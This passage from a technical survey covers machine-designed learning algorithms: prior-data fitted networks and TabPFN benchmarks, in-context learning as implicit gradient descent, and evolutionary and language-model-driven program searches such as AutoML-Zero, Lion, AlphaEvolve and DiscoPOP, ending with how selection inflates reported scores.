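When the learner only predicts labels and doesn't choose actions, the outer loop becomes ordinary supervised learning. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) called a network trained this way a prior-data fitted network, or PFN, in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. The designer writes a program that generates random datasets, for example by choosing a random function, sampling inputs and computing their labels. This program defines the prior, which specifies what kinds of dataset to expect and how often.

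Each training step draws a fresh dataset and hides some of its labels. The visible examples D and a query x go into a transformer, a network whose attention layers let each item in the input take in information from the others. The network returns a probability q for every possible label, and the training step adjusts the weights φ to raise the probability of the hidden label y. The loss is

ℓ(φ) = E[−log q_φ(y | x, D)]

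where E is the average over datasets drawn from the prior.

To see what minimises this loss, consider all the draws that happen to share the same D and x. Their hidden labels can still differ, because many functions fit the same few examples. Let p(y | x, D) be the share of these draws with label y. This is exactly what statisticians call the posterior predictive distribution, the prediction obtained by averaging over every function in the prior, with more weight on those that fit D better. The draws in question contribute an average loss of

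−Σ_y p(y | x, D) log q_φ(y | x, D) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q_φ)

H(p), the entropy of p, measures how uncertain the label is and does not depend on φ. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs the posterior predictive distribution for every D and x.

Suppose, for example, that a bandit arm's record D is two wins and one loss. Among random arms with that record, 60% of the next pulls win. A network that predicts a win with probability q therefore has an average loss of −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q), which is 0.683 at the observed frequency of 2/3 and reaches its minimum of 0.673 at 0.6. Training thus pushes the network towards the formula (w + 1)/(w + l + 2) for w wins and l losses, although its training data include neither the formula nor any arm's true probability.

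The argument assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent p and that training gets close to the minimum. It also covers only datasets that the prior generates. Other datasets add nothing to the loss, so the loss does not determine the network's output on them, just as design tasks with a = 2 did not determine how a step size would behave at a = 8.

Müller and colleagues checked the approximation on Gaussian processes, a family of random functions for which the exact answer is known. The network's averages and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. They then made the smoothness and scale of the functions random too, which rules out an exact formula. The network came closer to the correct predictions than two standard approximations, and was over 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other. *Uncertainty Quantification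 and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) explains that the standard methods repeat a long calculation for each new dataset, whereas a PFN does most of the computation once, in pre-training.

### TabPFN

The best-known PFN, TabPFN, predicts one column of a table from the others. For about twenty years, the usual choice for this task was gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each small tree corrects the errors of those before it. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are popular versions. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reported that TabPFN outperformed gradient-boosted trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows, 500 feature columns and 10 classes.

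TabPFN's prior builds each table from a random causal graph. Noise enters at the roots and passes along the edges through small neural networks, decision trees and other functions. The prior then uses some nodes as features and one as the target. It also damages some tables, for example by deleting values, so that the network learns to handle gaps. Pre-training on about 100 million such tables took two weeks on eight consumer-grade GPUs. TabPFN then takes the labelled and unlabelled rows of a real table together as input and predicts the missing labels in one pass.

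Hollmann and colleagues tested it on 29 classification and 28 regression datasets. They rescaled each dataset's scores so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0.

| Setting | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, default | 0.939 | 0.752 |
| Classification, tuned | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Regression, default | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Regression, tuned | 0.968 | 0.875 |

Default TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds on a classification dataset and beat rivals that had been tuned for four hours, which is the source of the widely quoted 5,140-fold speed-up. Rescaling the scores makes the gaps look large. If all the methods on a dataset scored between 0.90 and 0.92, a rescaled lead of 0.2 would be a real lead of 0.004. The time saved also depends on how many predictions are needed. With 10,000 rows and 10 columns, one further prediction took TabPFN 0.2 seconds and CatBoost 0.0002 seconds.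 A service that handles requests one at a time would therefore use up the four hours it had saved after 72,000 requests.

Later versions accept much larger tables. The limits below come from *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN. In these limits, v2 is the model published in *Nature*.

| Version | Rows | Features | Parameters (classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
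| v1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| v2 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million |
| 2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 million |
| 3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

These limits are not strict, and *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) gives a limit of 50,000 rows for version 2.5. It also lists a rival, TabICLv2, which handles a million rows and adds tree-based generators to its prior. For version 3.5, Prior Labs doubled the network's width and adjusted the prior to produce more of the kinds of tables that earlier versions handled badly. Developers can improve a learning algorithm by changing the prior, without writing any part of the algorithm themselves.

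### Where boosted trees still win

The broadest test so far is BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets introduced in *Beyond IID* (2026). It compared three tabular foundation models, including TabPFN-2.6, with eight conventional methods. At least one foundation model was significantly ahead on half of the datasets and level with the best conventional method on another 20%. On the remaining 42 datasets, the conventional methods clearly won. The foundation models were more likely to struggle on datasets with more than 100,000 training rows or with a grouped split, in which the test rows come from, say, a hospital absent from the training data. Several of the benchmark's authors work at Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, so the findings unfavourable to foundation models are more credible.

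Prior Labs reports that version 3.5 ranks first on BeyondArena overall, though tuned conventional neural networks still lead on grouped, time-ordered and large datasets. But for some of the grouped datasets, Prior Labs gave its own models the column identifying each row's group, which the benchmark's standard procedure removes. *Beyond IID* found that keeping this column changed the rankings on such data and helped TabPFN-2.6 substantially, so some of the newer model's progress on grouped data may come from the changed procedure. Prior Labs also has a commercial stake in the results, since SAP announced in May 2026 that it planned to buy the company.

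Results on medical data are less favourable to TabPFN. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN-2.5 with twelve conventional methods on twelve tasks, such as predicting whether a cancer patient would survive for five years. TabPFN beat the best conventional method on two tasks and lost on ten, mostly by less than 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Boosted trees were the best conventional method on eleven of the twelve tasks. The comparison is somewhat hard on TabPFN, since it had to beat the highest-scoring of twelve methods on each task. Some of the cohorts were also very large, with up to 139,528 patients. Of the 21 earlier clinical comparisons the paper lists, seven favoured TabPFN, seven favoured conventional methods and seven gave mixed results.

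They also found that TabPFN's median runtime was 5.5 times that of the best conventional model. Hollmann and colleagues' figure of 5,140 times faster differs because it includes hours of tuning for the rival models. TabPFN does save time when people would otherwise tune their tree models. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) reports that TabPFN needed a fraction of the time it took to tune and fit XGBoost.

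In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), whether TabPFN-3 or XGBoost did better depended on the dataset. XGBoost scored higher on two intensive-care datasets, MIMIC (0.819 vs. 0.792) and eICU (0.792 vs. 0.759). TabPFN-3 scored higher on datasets for diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer, by between 0.007 and 0.016.

### Which algorithm does the network run?

The training loss determines what a PFN should output but not how the network computes it. Researchers have studied that computation mostly on linear regression, where the labels are y = w·x for a hidden w that changes from task to task. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) began this work by training transformers on such tasks in 20 dimensions and comparing them with least squares, the best possible method for these tasks.

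von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent. Start from w = 0 with the loss ½Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². The slope is −Σyᵢxᵢ, so one step of size η gives w = ηΣyᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for a query x′ is

w·x′ = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x′)

An attention layer compares the query with each example and adds up the examples' values, weighted by how well they match. If the comparison is xᵢ·x′ and the value is ηyᵢ, the layer computes the sum above. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), which fit y = 2x, and η = 0.1, gradient descent moves w from 0 to 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1, so it predicts 3 for a query of 3. The attention layer gets the same prediction, 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3, without computing w. A second step, which a second layer can perform, moves w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5, closer to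 the correct answer of 6.

Training can find such weights. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer on random regression tasks, its weights matched the construction, apart from rescalings that don't change the output. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that the best possible layer of this type takes one gradient step. Trained networks with more layers learned to correct for differences in steepness between directions, and beat plain gradient descent. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) analyses this kind of correction. Von Oswald and colleagues call these networks "mesa-optimizers" because they minimise a loss of their own as they run. However, the construction leaves out the softmax, a step in standard attention that turns the comparisons into positive weights adding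 up to 1.

Larger networks seem to use a better method than a few steps of gradient descent. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained standard transformers on regression in eight dimensions. The predictions of a 16-layer network agreed closely with least squares and much less with one step of gradient descent. The networks' behaviour shifted from one textbook method to another as the researchers varied network depth and the noise in the data, and the largest networks approached the Bayesian answer. The researchers could also read an estimate of w from the later layers, which suggests that the network builds a small model internally.

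The theory of PFNs explains why size should matter in this way. With random weights w and noisy labels like those Akyürek and colleagues used, the posterior predictive average is ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls w towards zero. Without noise, it becomes least squares. Training therefore pushes any network towards that answer, and a single simplified layer can get no closer than gradient descent. The evidence is weaker for TabPFN itself. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, cutting TabPFN-3 from 24 layers to 12 lowered its score on MIMIC only from 0.792 to 0.789. If every layer performed a necessary step of some iterative method, the score should have fallen further.

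### Do language models learn this way?

Language models also learn from examples in a prompt, but their outer loop trains them to predict the next word of ordinary text. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models pairs of numbers from linear and non-linear functions, and found that they could perform regression without any change to their weights. But good predictions do not show which algorithm a model used, since several can give nearly the same answer to the same data.

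Some researchers have claimed that in-context learning in language models is implicit gradient descent. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the regression results do not support this, because those networks were trained only on sequences of examples from one family of tasks, which is unlike training on text. The weights constructed to perform gradient descent also differ from those of real models. At the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the weight matrices would have to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse.

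Their most direct argument concerns order. Gradient descent on a batch adds up the slopes of all the examples, so shuffling them changes nothing: 2 + 8 is the same as 8 + 2. LLaMA-7B's predictions did change when Shen and colleagues rearranged eight examples in the prompt. They varied more than the predictions of copies fine-tuned on the same examples with methods that do depend somewhat on order. (Müller and colleagues' PFN avoids this problem because they removed the network's information about position.)

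Shen and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning, which uses gradient descent to change the model's weights. The two produced different rankings of likely next words, and fine-tuning needed far more examples to reach about the same accuracy. On a task of sorting news articles by topic, for example, accuracy after fine-tuning was 42% with 8 examples and 69% with 512.

These results rule out an exact match between prompting and ordinary gradient descent in LLaMA-7B. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the model trains a small internal model, because Shen and colleagues could test only a few of the places where such a model might be. Shen and colleagues regard the question as open, and von Oswald and colleagues had expected their mechanism to explain only part of in-context learning.

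The main alternative, which *Context Collapse* (2026) traces to Xie and colleagues, is that the examples help a language model infer which task it faces. A few labelled headlines would be enough to identify topic sorting, which the model already learned to do from its training text. This account is consistent with how few examples the model needs, and it makes the model resemble a PFN whose prior is a large body of human writing. It does not by itself explain how a model fits a numerical function it has not encountered before.

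## How are learning algorithms found by searching over programs?

A search over programs produces a learning algorithm as code that researchers can read. The learning algorithm inside a trained network is spread over its weights, so researchers have to infer it from the network's behavior. Gradient descent is poorly suited to searching over programs because it needs small changes to have small effects, and changing one line can stop a program from running. Most program searches therefore use evolution, as genetic programming does. For decades these searches changed programs at random, but since about 2023 researchers have also used language models to write the changes.

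### Starting from empty programs

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to evolve complete learning algorithms from high-school mathematics. Each candidate program has a small memory and three functions. Setup gives the numbers in memory their starting values, Predict turns an input into a prediction, and Learn changes the numbers once the correct answer is known. Each line of code applies one of 65 operations, such as multiplying a vector by a number, to values in memory. Real and colleagues left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning, so the search had to build these from the basic operations.

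The evaluator clears the memory and runs Setup once. For each training example, it runs Predict, which receives only the input, and then Learn, which also receives the label. It then runs Predict alone on new examples and measures the error. The candidate's score is its median result over several tasks.

Four lines in Learn are enough to fit a straight line through the origin:

error = label − prediction  
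step = error × rate  
change = step × input  
weight = weight + change

Suppose the weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. An input of 2 with label 4 gives an error of 4, a step of 0.4 and a change of 0.8, so the weight moves to 0.8, closer to the correct value of 2. If the first line subtracted in the opposite order, the weight would move to −0.8. With only the first three lines, the weight would stay at 0, and the program would score no better than an empty one. Selection can't favor programs that are almost right in this way, which is why good programs are so hard to find. On linear regression, Real and colleagues found about one acceptable program in 10 million random ones, even after fixing the program's length and allowing only the necessary operations.

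Evolution improves on random sampling by reusing partial successes. Each worker process keeps a population of 100 to 1,000 candidates, all of them empty at first. In one cycle, it picks ten at random and copies the one with the best score. It then usually mutates the copy in one of three ways:

- It inserts or deletes one instruction.
- It replaces every instruction in one function with random ones.
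- It changes one argument of an instruction, such as a constant or a memory address.

The new candidate joins the population, and the oldest one leaves, however good its score. A successful program therefore survives only through its descendants.

On linear regression this was five times as efficient as random search, and the advantage grew on harder tasks. Real and colleagues also sped up evaluation. Their system recorded a candidate's predictions over a few steps and reused an old score if another program had already made the same predictions. With this and other shortcuts, one processor core could process 2,000 to 10,000 candidates a second.

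In the best-known result, Real and colleagues searched for programs that could solve tasks whose labels came from small random neural networks. With only one task, the search found a program with that network's weights written into the code. With 100 tasks, each from a network with different weights, no single set of weights worked, and the search found a program that trains a two-layer network by gradient descent, including the backpropagation step. This agrees with Kirsch's point that learning requires something unknown in the tasks. However, Real and colleagues allowed only the operations that such a network needs in this experiment, so the search space strongly favoured this result.

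A second experiment, on pairs of image classes from CIFAR-10, removed that restriction. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a two-layer network on pairs that the search had not used. The best program added noise to its inputs, rescaled each gradient to length one and made its final predictions with the sum of the weights from all training steps. All three resemble techniques people had already invented. On the full-size images, the program reached 84.1% accuracy, versus 82.2% for the two-layer network and 77.7% for logistic regression, a simpler linear method. The comparison was fair in that both baselines were tuned with as much computation as it took to discover and tune the evolved program. But both were weak by the standards of image recognition, and the search space could not express convolution, a standard component of stronger classifiers.

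The training conditions also affected which algorithms evolved. When candidates had only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs added noise inside the network, a known protection against overfitting, compared with none of 30 when they had 800. When candidates had to learn in 10 passes over the data, all 30 runs developed a step size that shrank over time, compared with 3 of 30 when they had 100 passes. With ten image classes instead of two, 24 of 30 runs calculated the step size from the average of the weights, but Real and colleagues could not explain why.

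These programs were hard to understand and reuse, even though their code was readable. A program might set its step size to the product of two unrelated numbers because that value happened to work well on the design tasks. To adapt such a program to new tasks, Real and colleagues had to find the product and replace it by hand with a constant they could tune.

### How Lion came out of an evolved program

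In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) kept backpropagation and used the same kind of evolution to search only for the optimiser. They filled the first population with copies of AdamW instead of empty programs. The search combined 45 mathematical functions and could change AdamW's two running records in any way. Starting from a good human-written program mattered because even the best of 2 million random programs was much worse than AdamW.

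Each search generated up to 300,000 programs, but the evaluator ran only 20,000 to 30,000 of them. The others had errors or were equivalent to programs it had already scored. Each evaluation trained a small model and took up to 20 minutes on one TPU chip. The whole search, including restarts, used about 3,000 chip-days.

Chen and colleagues wanted to train models that could be more than 10,000 times larger than those used to score programs. In many runs, the search overfitted to the small scoring tasks, so the score kept rising after performance on larger tasks had begun to fall. They therefore tested promising programs on tasks ten times larger than the small ones, and those that beat the baseline there were tested again on tasks a hundred times larger. Runs in which overfitting began later tended to produce better optimisers.

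By the end of a search, about 70% of the lines in a typical program had no effect on its output. Mutations changed only one line at a time, so these lines were useful as steps towards larger changes. The system removed them from the winning program, and Chen and colleagues then simplified the rest. In the table, g is the slope, θ is the weight, lr is the value from the learning-rate schedule, and m and v are the two stored numbers.

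| Evolved calculation | What Chen and colleagues did with it |
|---|---|
| g = arcsin(clip(g, lr)) | deleted it, with no drop in quality |
| m = 0.101g + 0.899v | kept it, with 0.899 rounded to 0.9 |
| v = −0.109g + 1.109m | merged it with the line above |
| update = m / √(m × m) | replaced it with sign(m) |
| update = update + 0.4602θ | kept it as weight decay of adjustable strength |
| m = cosh(update) | deleted it, because the next step overwrites m |
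| update = update × 0.0002 × lr | kept it as an adjustable step size |

The merger is the least obvious step. Substituting the second line into the third gives

v ← −0.109g + 1.109(0.101g + 0.899v) = 0.003g + 0.997v

So v is an ordinary running average of the slopes, and the program needs no second record. Chen and colleagues rounded 0.997 to about 0.99, which shortens the average's memory from roughly 330 steps to 100. The final optimiser, Lion, is therefore partly a human design. In the table below, m is Lion's single running average, η is the step size, and λ is the strength of weight decay. The AdamW column omits two minor corrections.

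| Step | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Combine old and new slopes | m ← 0.9m + 0.1g | c = 0.9m + 0.1g |
| Record their typical size | v ← 0.999v + 0.001g² | no such step |
| Choose the change | u = m / √v | u = sign(c) |
| Move the weight | θ ← θ − η(u + λθ) | θ ← θ − η(u + λθ) |
| Update the stored average | already done | m ← 0.99m + 0.01g |

The evolved program, Lion, keeps AdamW's structure but replaces the average of squared slopes under the square root with m × m, so only the sign of m is left. If the slope at a weight is always the same, u is 1 or −1 in both optimisers. If the slope alternates between 3 and −1, its average is 1 and its average square is 5, so AdamW's u is about 1/√5, or 0.45, while Lion's is still 1. Lion therefore takes larger steps on noisy slopes, and its users have to choose a smaller η and a larger λ.

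Lion also gives the newest slope a weight of 10% in the current step but only 1% in the stored average, so it can respond quickly to a change without losing its longer record. It stores one number per model weight instead of two, which saves memory. Chen and colleagues trained one image model on 8 TPU chips with Lion, while AdamW needed at least 16.

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, the paper that introduced Lion, reports tests that favoured it by widely varying amounts. On ImageNet, Lion raised the accuracy of a mid-sized vision transformer from 75.5% to 77.4%, but the gain shrank to 0.65 points with strong data augmentation, and was only 0.1 points for ResNet-50, an older type of network. Language models of up to 7.5 billion parameters predicted text equally well throughout training whether they were trained with Lion or with Adafactor, a hand-designed relative of Adam,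 but those trained with Lion did slightly better on later tasks.

An earlier hand-designed optimiser, signSGD, also used the sign of the slope, and Chen and colleagues compare Lion with it. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports another evolutionary search that found an optimiser with sign-based updates, though this one kept some of Adam's adaptive terms. That adds some evidence that the sign is useful. The optimiser also had shorter running averages than Adam, but that may only be because the search scored it on 500-step runs.

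This approach is less practical in reinforcement learning. Goldie and colleagues point out that a single run of the search that found Lion took 30,000 evaluations, and that each evaluation of a reinforcement learning rule also needs a simulated environment. Programs with different structures are also hard to run in parallel on one GPU. For these reasons, they left direct evolution of programs out of their experiments.

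### What changes when a language model writes the candidates

A language model can replace the random mutations, as in FunSearch (2023) and its successor AlphaEvolve (2025). *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as a population of programs, a language model that varies them, and an evaluator that the user typically supplies.

The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple working program and the evaluator. The program is the first entry in an archive. The system selects some of the better programs from the archive and puts their code into a prompt with instructions. The language model replies with a change to the code. The system compiles and runs the changed program, and the evaluator returns a score. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes it, only correct programs with high scores enter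 the archive, where they can become the parents of later candidates.

Always choosing the highest scorer would soon fill the archive with near-copies of one program. To prevent this, FunSearch divides its archive into "islands" that evolve separately, and periodically replaces the programs in the worst islands with programs from the others. AlphaEvolve also draws on MAP-Elites, a method that keeps good programs of different kinds, such as short and long ones, even if their scores aren't the highest overall.

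In random evolution, most of the effort goes into programs that can't work. Chen and colleagues added an automatic filter because invalid programs could otherwise overwhelm their search. Language models are trained on a lot of working code, so they usually define variables before using them, give functions the right inputs and change dependent lines together. A language model can write "sign(m)" in one edit, whereas the Lion search needed a multiplication, a square root and a division to get the sign of a number.

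The same training also draws the candidates towards published methods. In their survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026) conclude that language models can recombine and refine patterns from their training data, but that researchers disagree about how far they can find truly new ideas. The prompt also draws the model towards its earlier programs, which may be one reason why FunSearch's results vary so much between runs. According to Peran and colleagues, only 4 of 140 runs found its best-known result, a large "cap set" in combinatorics.

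The cost of a search depends mainly on the cost of evaluating each program. According to Smith (2026) in *The Little Scientist*, one of FunSearch's mathematical results took 2 million programs and $800 to $1,400 in cloud computing, which is less than a tenth of a cent per program. The search was this cheap only because a computer can quickly check the mathematical construction each program produces. If each program had to train a model for 20 minutes, as in the Lion search, 2 million programs would take about 76 years on one chip.

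To reduce language model costs, AlphaEvolve uses a small, fast model for most candidates and a stronger one for the most important changes. Google has not released its infrastructure, so others can't repeat AlphaEvolve's runs exactly. However, *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version of the loop and reports that it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

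These searches still need human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months working out how to state the problem and its constraints so that the search would produce valid solutions. Most of AlphaEvolve's published results aren't learning algorithms. They include mathematical constructions, a method for scheduling jobs in Google's data centres and a version of one part of Gemini's training code that runs 23% faster. The faster code computes the same result as before, so it doesn't change how the model learns.

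### A loss for learning from preferences

Developers often improve language models by training them on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people prefer. Lu, Chan and Holt (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had a language model design part of the learning algorithm for this training by writing new loss functions as code. After each proposal, they trained a model with the new loss, measured its performance and gave the result to the language model before it made the next proposal.

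The best result, DiscoPOP, combines two known loss functions adaptively instead of in a fixed ratio. They are the logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the exponential loss, e⁻ᶻ, where z measures how strongly the model being trained favours the preferred answer and is negative when it favours the wrong one. At z = 3, where the model is clearly right, the two losses are almost equal, at 0.049 and 0.050. At z = −3, the logistic loss is 3.0 and the exponential loss is 20.1, so the exponential loss puts far more emphasis on pairs that the model gets wrong.

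Lu and colleagues report state-of-the-art performance and successful transfer to held-out tasks. The search covered only the loss, while humans designed gradient descent and the rest of the training procedure. DiscoPOP also illustrates the tendency to stay close to known methods, since both of its ingredients are textbook formulas. But nobody had published this combination, and the search found it without expert guidance.

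*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) addressed the same problem with an outer loop that adjusted the parameters of a family of mathematical functions instead of asking a language model for code. It designed the loss on simulated robot tasks, which take less compute to run, and then transferred it to language models, whereas Lu and colleagues scored their candidates directly on the final task. The two searches changed different parts of the objective, so a developer could in principle combine their results.

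### Reinforcement learning with the standard methods forbidden

Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, searched for complete update rules. To discourage the search from reusing known methods, they tried prohibiting bootstrapping, value-based methods such as DQN, and actor-critic methods, in which one part of the agent chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. They kept the agent's network and optimiser fixed, so candidates could differ only in their update rules.

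Each candidate was a full Python program. In 65% of cases, the language model rewrote one major part of an existing rule, guided by the rule's scores and error messages. In the other 35%, it combined two rules. Sygkounas and colleagues avoided small edits because early rules had structural faults that such edits couldn't repair.

When combining rules, the system chose the second parent by a mixture of its fitness F and the difference d between its code and that of the first parent, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

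S = 0.5F + 0.5d

A near-copy with F = 0.6 and d = 0.05 scores 0.325, while a weaker but very different rule with F = 0.4 and d = 0.7 scores 0.55 and is more likely to be chosen. Balancing the two terms seems to have helped, since the best fitness was 0.65 to 0.69 with equal weights, compared with 0.50 or 0.56 with weight on only one term.

The evaluator trained each candidate five times in each of five environments. A new rule replaced the weakest member of the population if its fitness was at least the current average. One generation took about 30 hours on four high-end GPUs, so a ten-generation search used about 1,200 GPU-hours. It produced 240 candidates per island, about a hundredth as many as the Lion search evaluated. Rules written by GPT-5.2 reached a fitness of 0.65 to 0.69, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for those written by Claude 4.5 Opus, which Sygkounas and colleagues did not develop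 further.

Both of the final rules learn a model of the environment and use it to plan. The first, CG-FPD, simulates many short sequences of actions and scores them by their predicted reward and the risk that the episode will end. It then improves the best sequences over a few rounds, averages their first actions and trains the agent to choose the average action. The second, DF-CWP-CP, differentiates through the simulated future to calculate how changing the agent would affect the outcome, and gives less weight to predictions with low confidence.

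The table compares the two rules with the best of four standard hand-written methods: PPO, A2C, DQN and SAC. Higher scores are better.

| Environment | Role | Best standard method | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | design task | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| LunarLander | design task | 250 | 241 | 261 |
| MountainCar | design task | −128 | −106 | −109 |
| Acrobot | design task | −62 | −91 | −79 |
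| HalfCheetah | design task | 4,989 | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Inverted Pendulum | held-out | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Swimmer | held-out | 95 | 248 | 220 |
| Reacher | held-out | −2.05 | −2.67 | −5.43 |
| Pusher | held-out | −25.5 | −27.2 | −39.9 |
| Walker2d | held-out | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |

The evolved rules did much better on Swimmer and somewhat better on MountainCar, but they did worse on five of the ten tasks, and much worse on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The scores come from the best moment of each training run, and in most environments the agents reached a high level but often failed to hold it until the end.

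All of these scores were also measured after a further round of tuning. After evolution, a language model proposed a range for every constant in each rule, and the system tried random values from those ranges. Sygkounas and colleagues considered this step necessary because a good rule can perform badly with poor constants. The comparison includes no untuned scores, so we can't tell how much of the performance came from the evolved rules and how much from the tuning. They also report the best tuned result for each environment. This weakens the test of transfer, because it suggests that the held-out tasks influenced the choice of constants.

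The ban was only partly effective. The initial instructions excluded cross-entropy methods and imitation learning, yet CG-FPD improves its plans with the cross-entropy method and trains the agent to imitate the planner. The fitness score measured only reward, so it did not penalize candidates that broke the rules. Sygkounas and colleagues describe the results as new combinations of existing mechanisms.

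Adding one of the forbidden mechanisms, a bootstrapped estimate of future reward, to CG-FPD lowered its best score on all three tasks listed, for example from 241 to 195 on LunarLander, although results became more consistent between runs. This shows that CG-FPD works well without bootstrapping. It is weaker evidence against bootstrapping in general, because the search had shaped every other part of the rule to work without it.

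### Does it help to reason like a scientist?

Evolutionary systems give the language model little more than programs and scores. Smith wanted to know whether a model would search better if it worked like a scientist. In The Little Scientist, the language model GLM-4.7 states a hypothesis, predicts a range for the next score, writes the code and tests it. It must then explain any difference between the prediction and the result. If several attempts bring no improvement, a second agent starts without the record of past experiments. It receives an assumption to question and an idea from an unrelated field, such as architecture.

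The task was to find the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. The search produced DALE, a small learning algorithm that estimates such a pattern from a set of DNA sequences. On 132 datasets, DALE scored an average of 0.842, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a widely used tool, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also ran 11 times faster than STREME. Its lead in score was the same when Smith left out the 15 datasets used for feedback during development. The search used 229 million tokens, which Smith prices at a few hundred dollars.

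Smith then removed parts of the procedure to find out which mattered. Smith ran each of ten versions ten times, with 15 attempts per run. For comparison, Smith collected about 200 programs that the model had written without feedback, each in a single attempt, and calculated the expected score of the best of 15 such programs, which uses as many evaluations as one run of the loop.

| Method | Average score after 15 attempts | Tokens per run |
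|---|---|---|
| Full scientific procedure | 0.794 | 111 million |
| Best of 15 separate programs | 0.846 | 15 million |
| Short prompt with the last attempt | 0.890 | 7 million |

Smith preregistered the assumption that no reduced version would beat the full procedure, but the results contradicted it. The full procedure cost about seven times as much as independent attempts and did worse. The best version received only the problem, the scoring interface, a baseline program and its last attempt. The model also predicted its results poorly. Depending on the version, between 32% and 61% of scores fell inside the predicted range, and most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic.

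These scores came from 15 synthetic datasets. On 53 real datasets that the search had not used, the short prompt lost its lead. Its best program scored 0.874, compared with 0.877 for the best from the full procedure and 0.876 for the best single attempt. In one run, the score on the real data rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 while the score on the synthetic data kept improving, much as in the Lion search.

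The results don't show that evolution is better than repeated sampling, though Smith takes them as support for the evolutionary approach, with its populations and external selection. OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve, three open-source systems similar to AlphaEvolve, scored between 0.85 and 0.86 on the same real data. One run built on CodeEvolve reached 0.882, the highest score in the study, but two repeats scored 0.805 and 0.702.

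The quality of the feedback may matter more than the reasoning procedure. In a version without the scientific steps, replacing detailed results for each dataset with a single number lowered the average best score by 0.038. An early phase of the project also stalled while a bug was deleting the detailed results before the model could read them. However, Smith changed the benchmark and the prompt at the same time as fixing the bug.

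Smith concludes that such agents only sample and recombine what their training gave them. The study tested only one language model on one task, which is too little to support that conclusion, and with ten runs per version it could not reliably detect differences between versions smaller than 0.063. The evidence against the full procedure is stronger, because it did about 0.05 worse than a much larger pool of single attempts.

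## Do machine-designed learning algorithms beat hand-designed ones in fair tests?

Some machine-designed algorithms beat hand-designed ones. TabPFN beats tuned boosted trees on many small tables, and DiscoRL outscored every published hand-designed rule on Atari, although it was designed on those same games. But VeLO lost its advantage when other people chose the tasks, and Smith's best prompt lost its lead on real DNA data.

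A fair test needs held-out tasks, because a generated learner may depend on peculiarities of its design tasks, as the step size of 0.5 depended on a = 2. It also needs a hand-designed baseline tuned as carefully as the new algorithm, with the same compute budget for both. Each algorithm needs several runs, since a network trained twice from different random weights usually gets two different scores. Whether the outer loop's compute should count towards the budget depends on the use. If thousands of people reuse an update rule, the compute spent finding it is spread across all of them, but if a program is designed for a single dataset, its benefit on that dataset has to justify the whole search.

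### How selection inflates a score

An outer loop usually reports the highest score it found. Suppose it tries 1,000 candidates that all have a true accuracy of 80%, and that chance shifts each measured accuracy by a standard deviation of 1 point. If these errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability that one score is less than x points above 80 is Φ(x), the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x, and the probability that all 1,000 scores are below that level is Φ(x)¹⁰⁰⁰. This equals one half when Φ(x) is about 0.9993, which happens at x = 3.2, so the search will typically report about 83.2% for an algorithm with a true accuracy of 80%.

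| Equally good candidates | Expected excess of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

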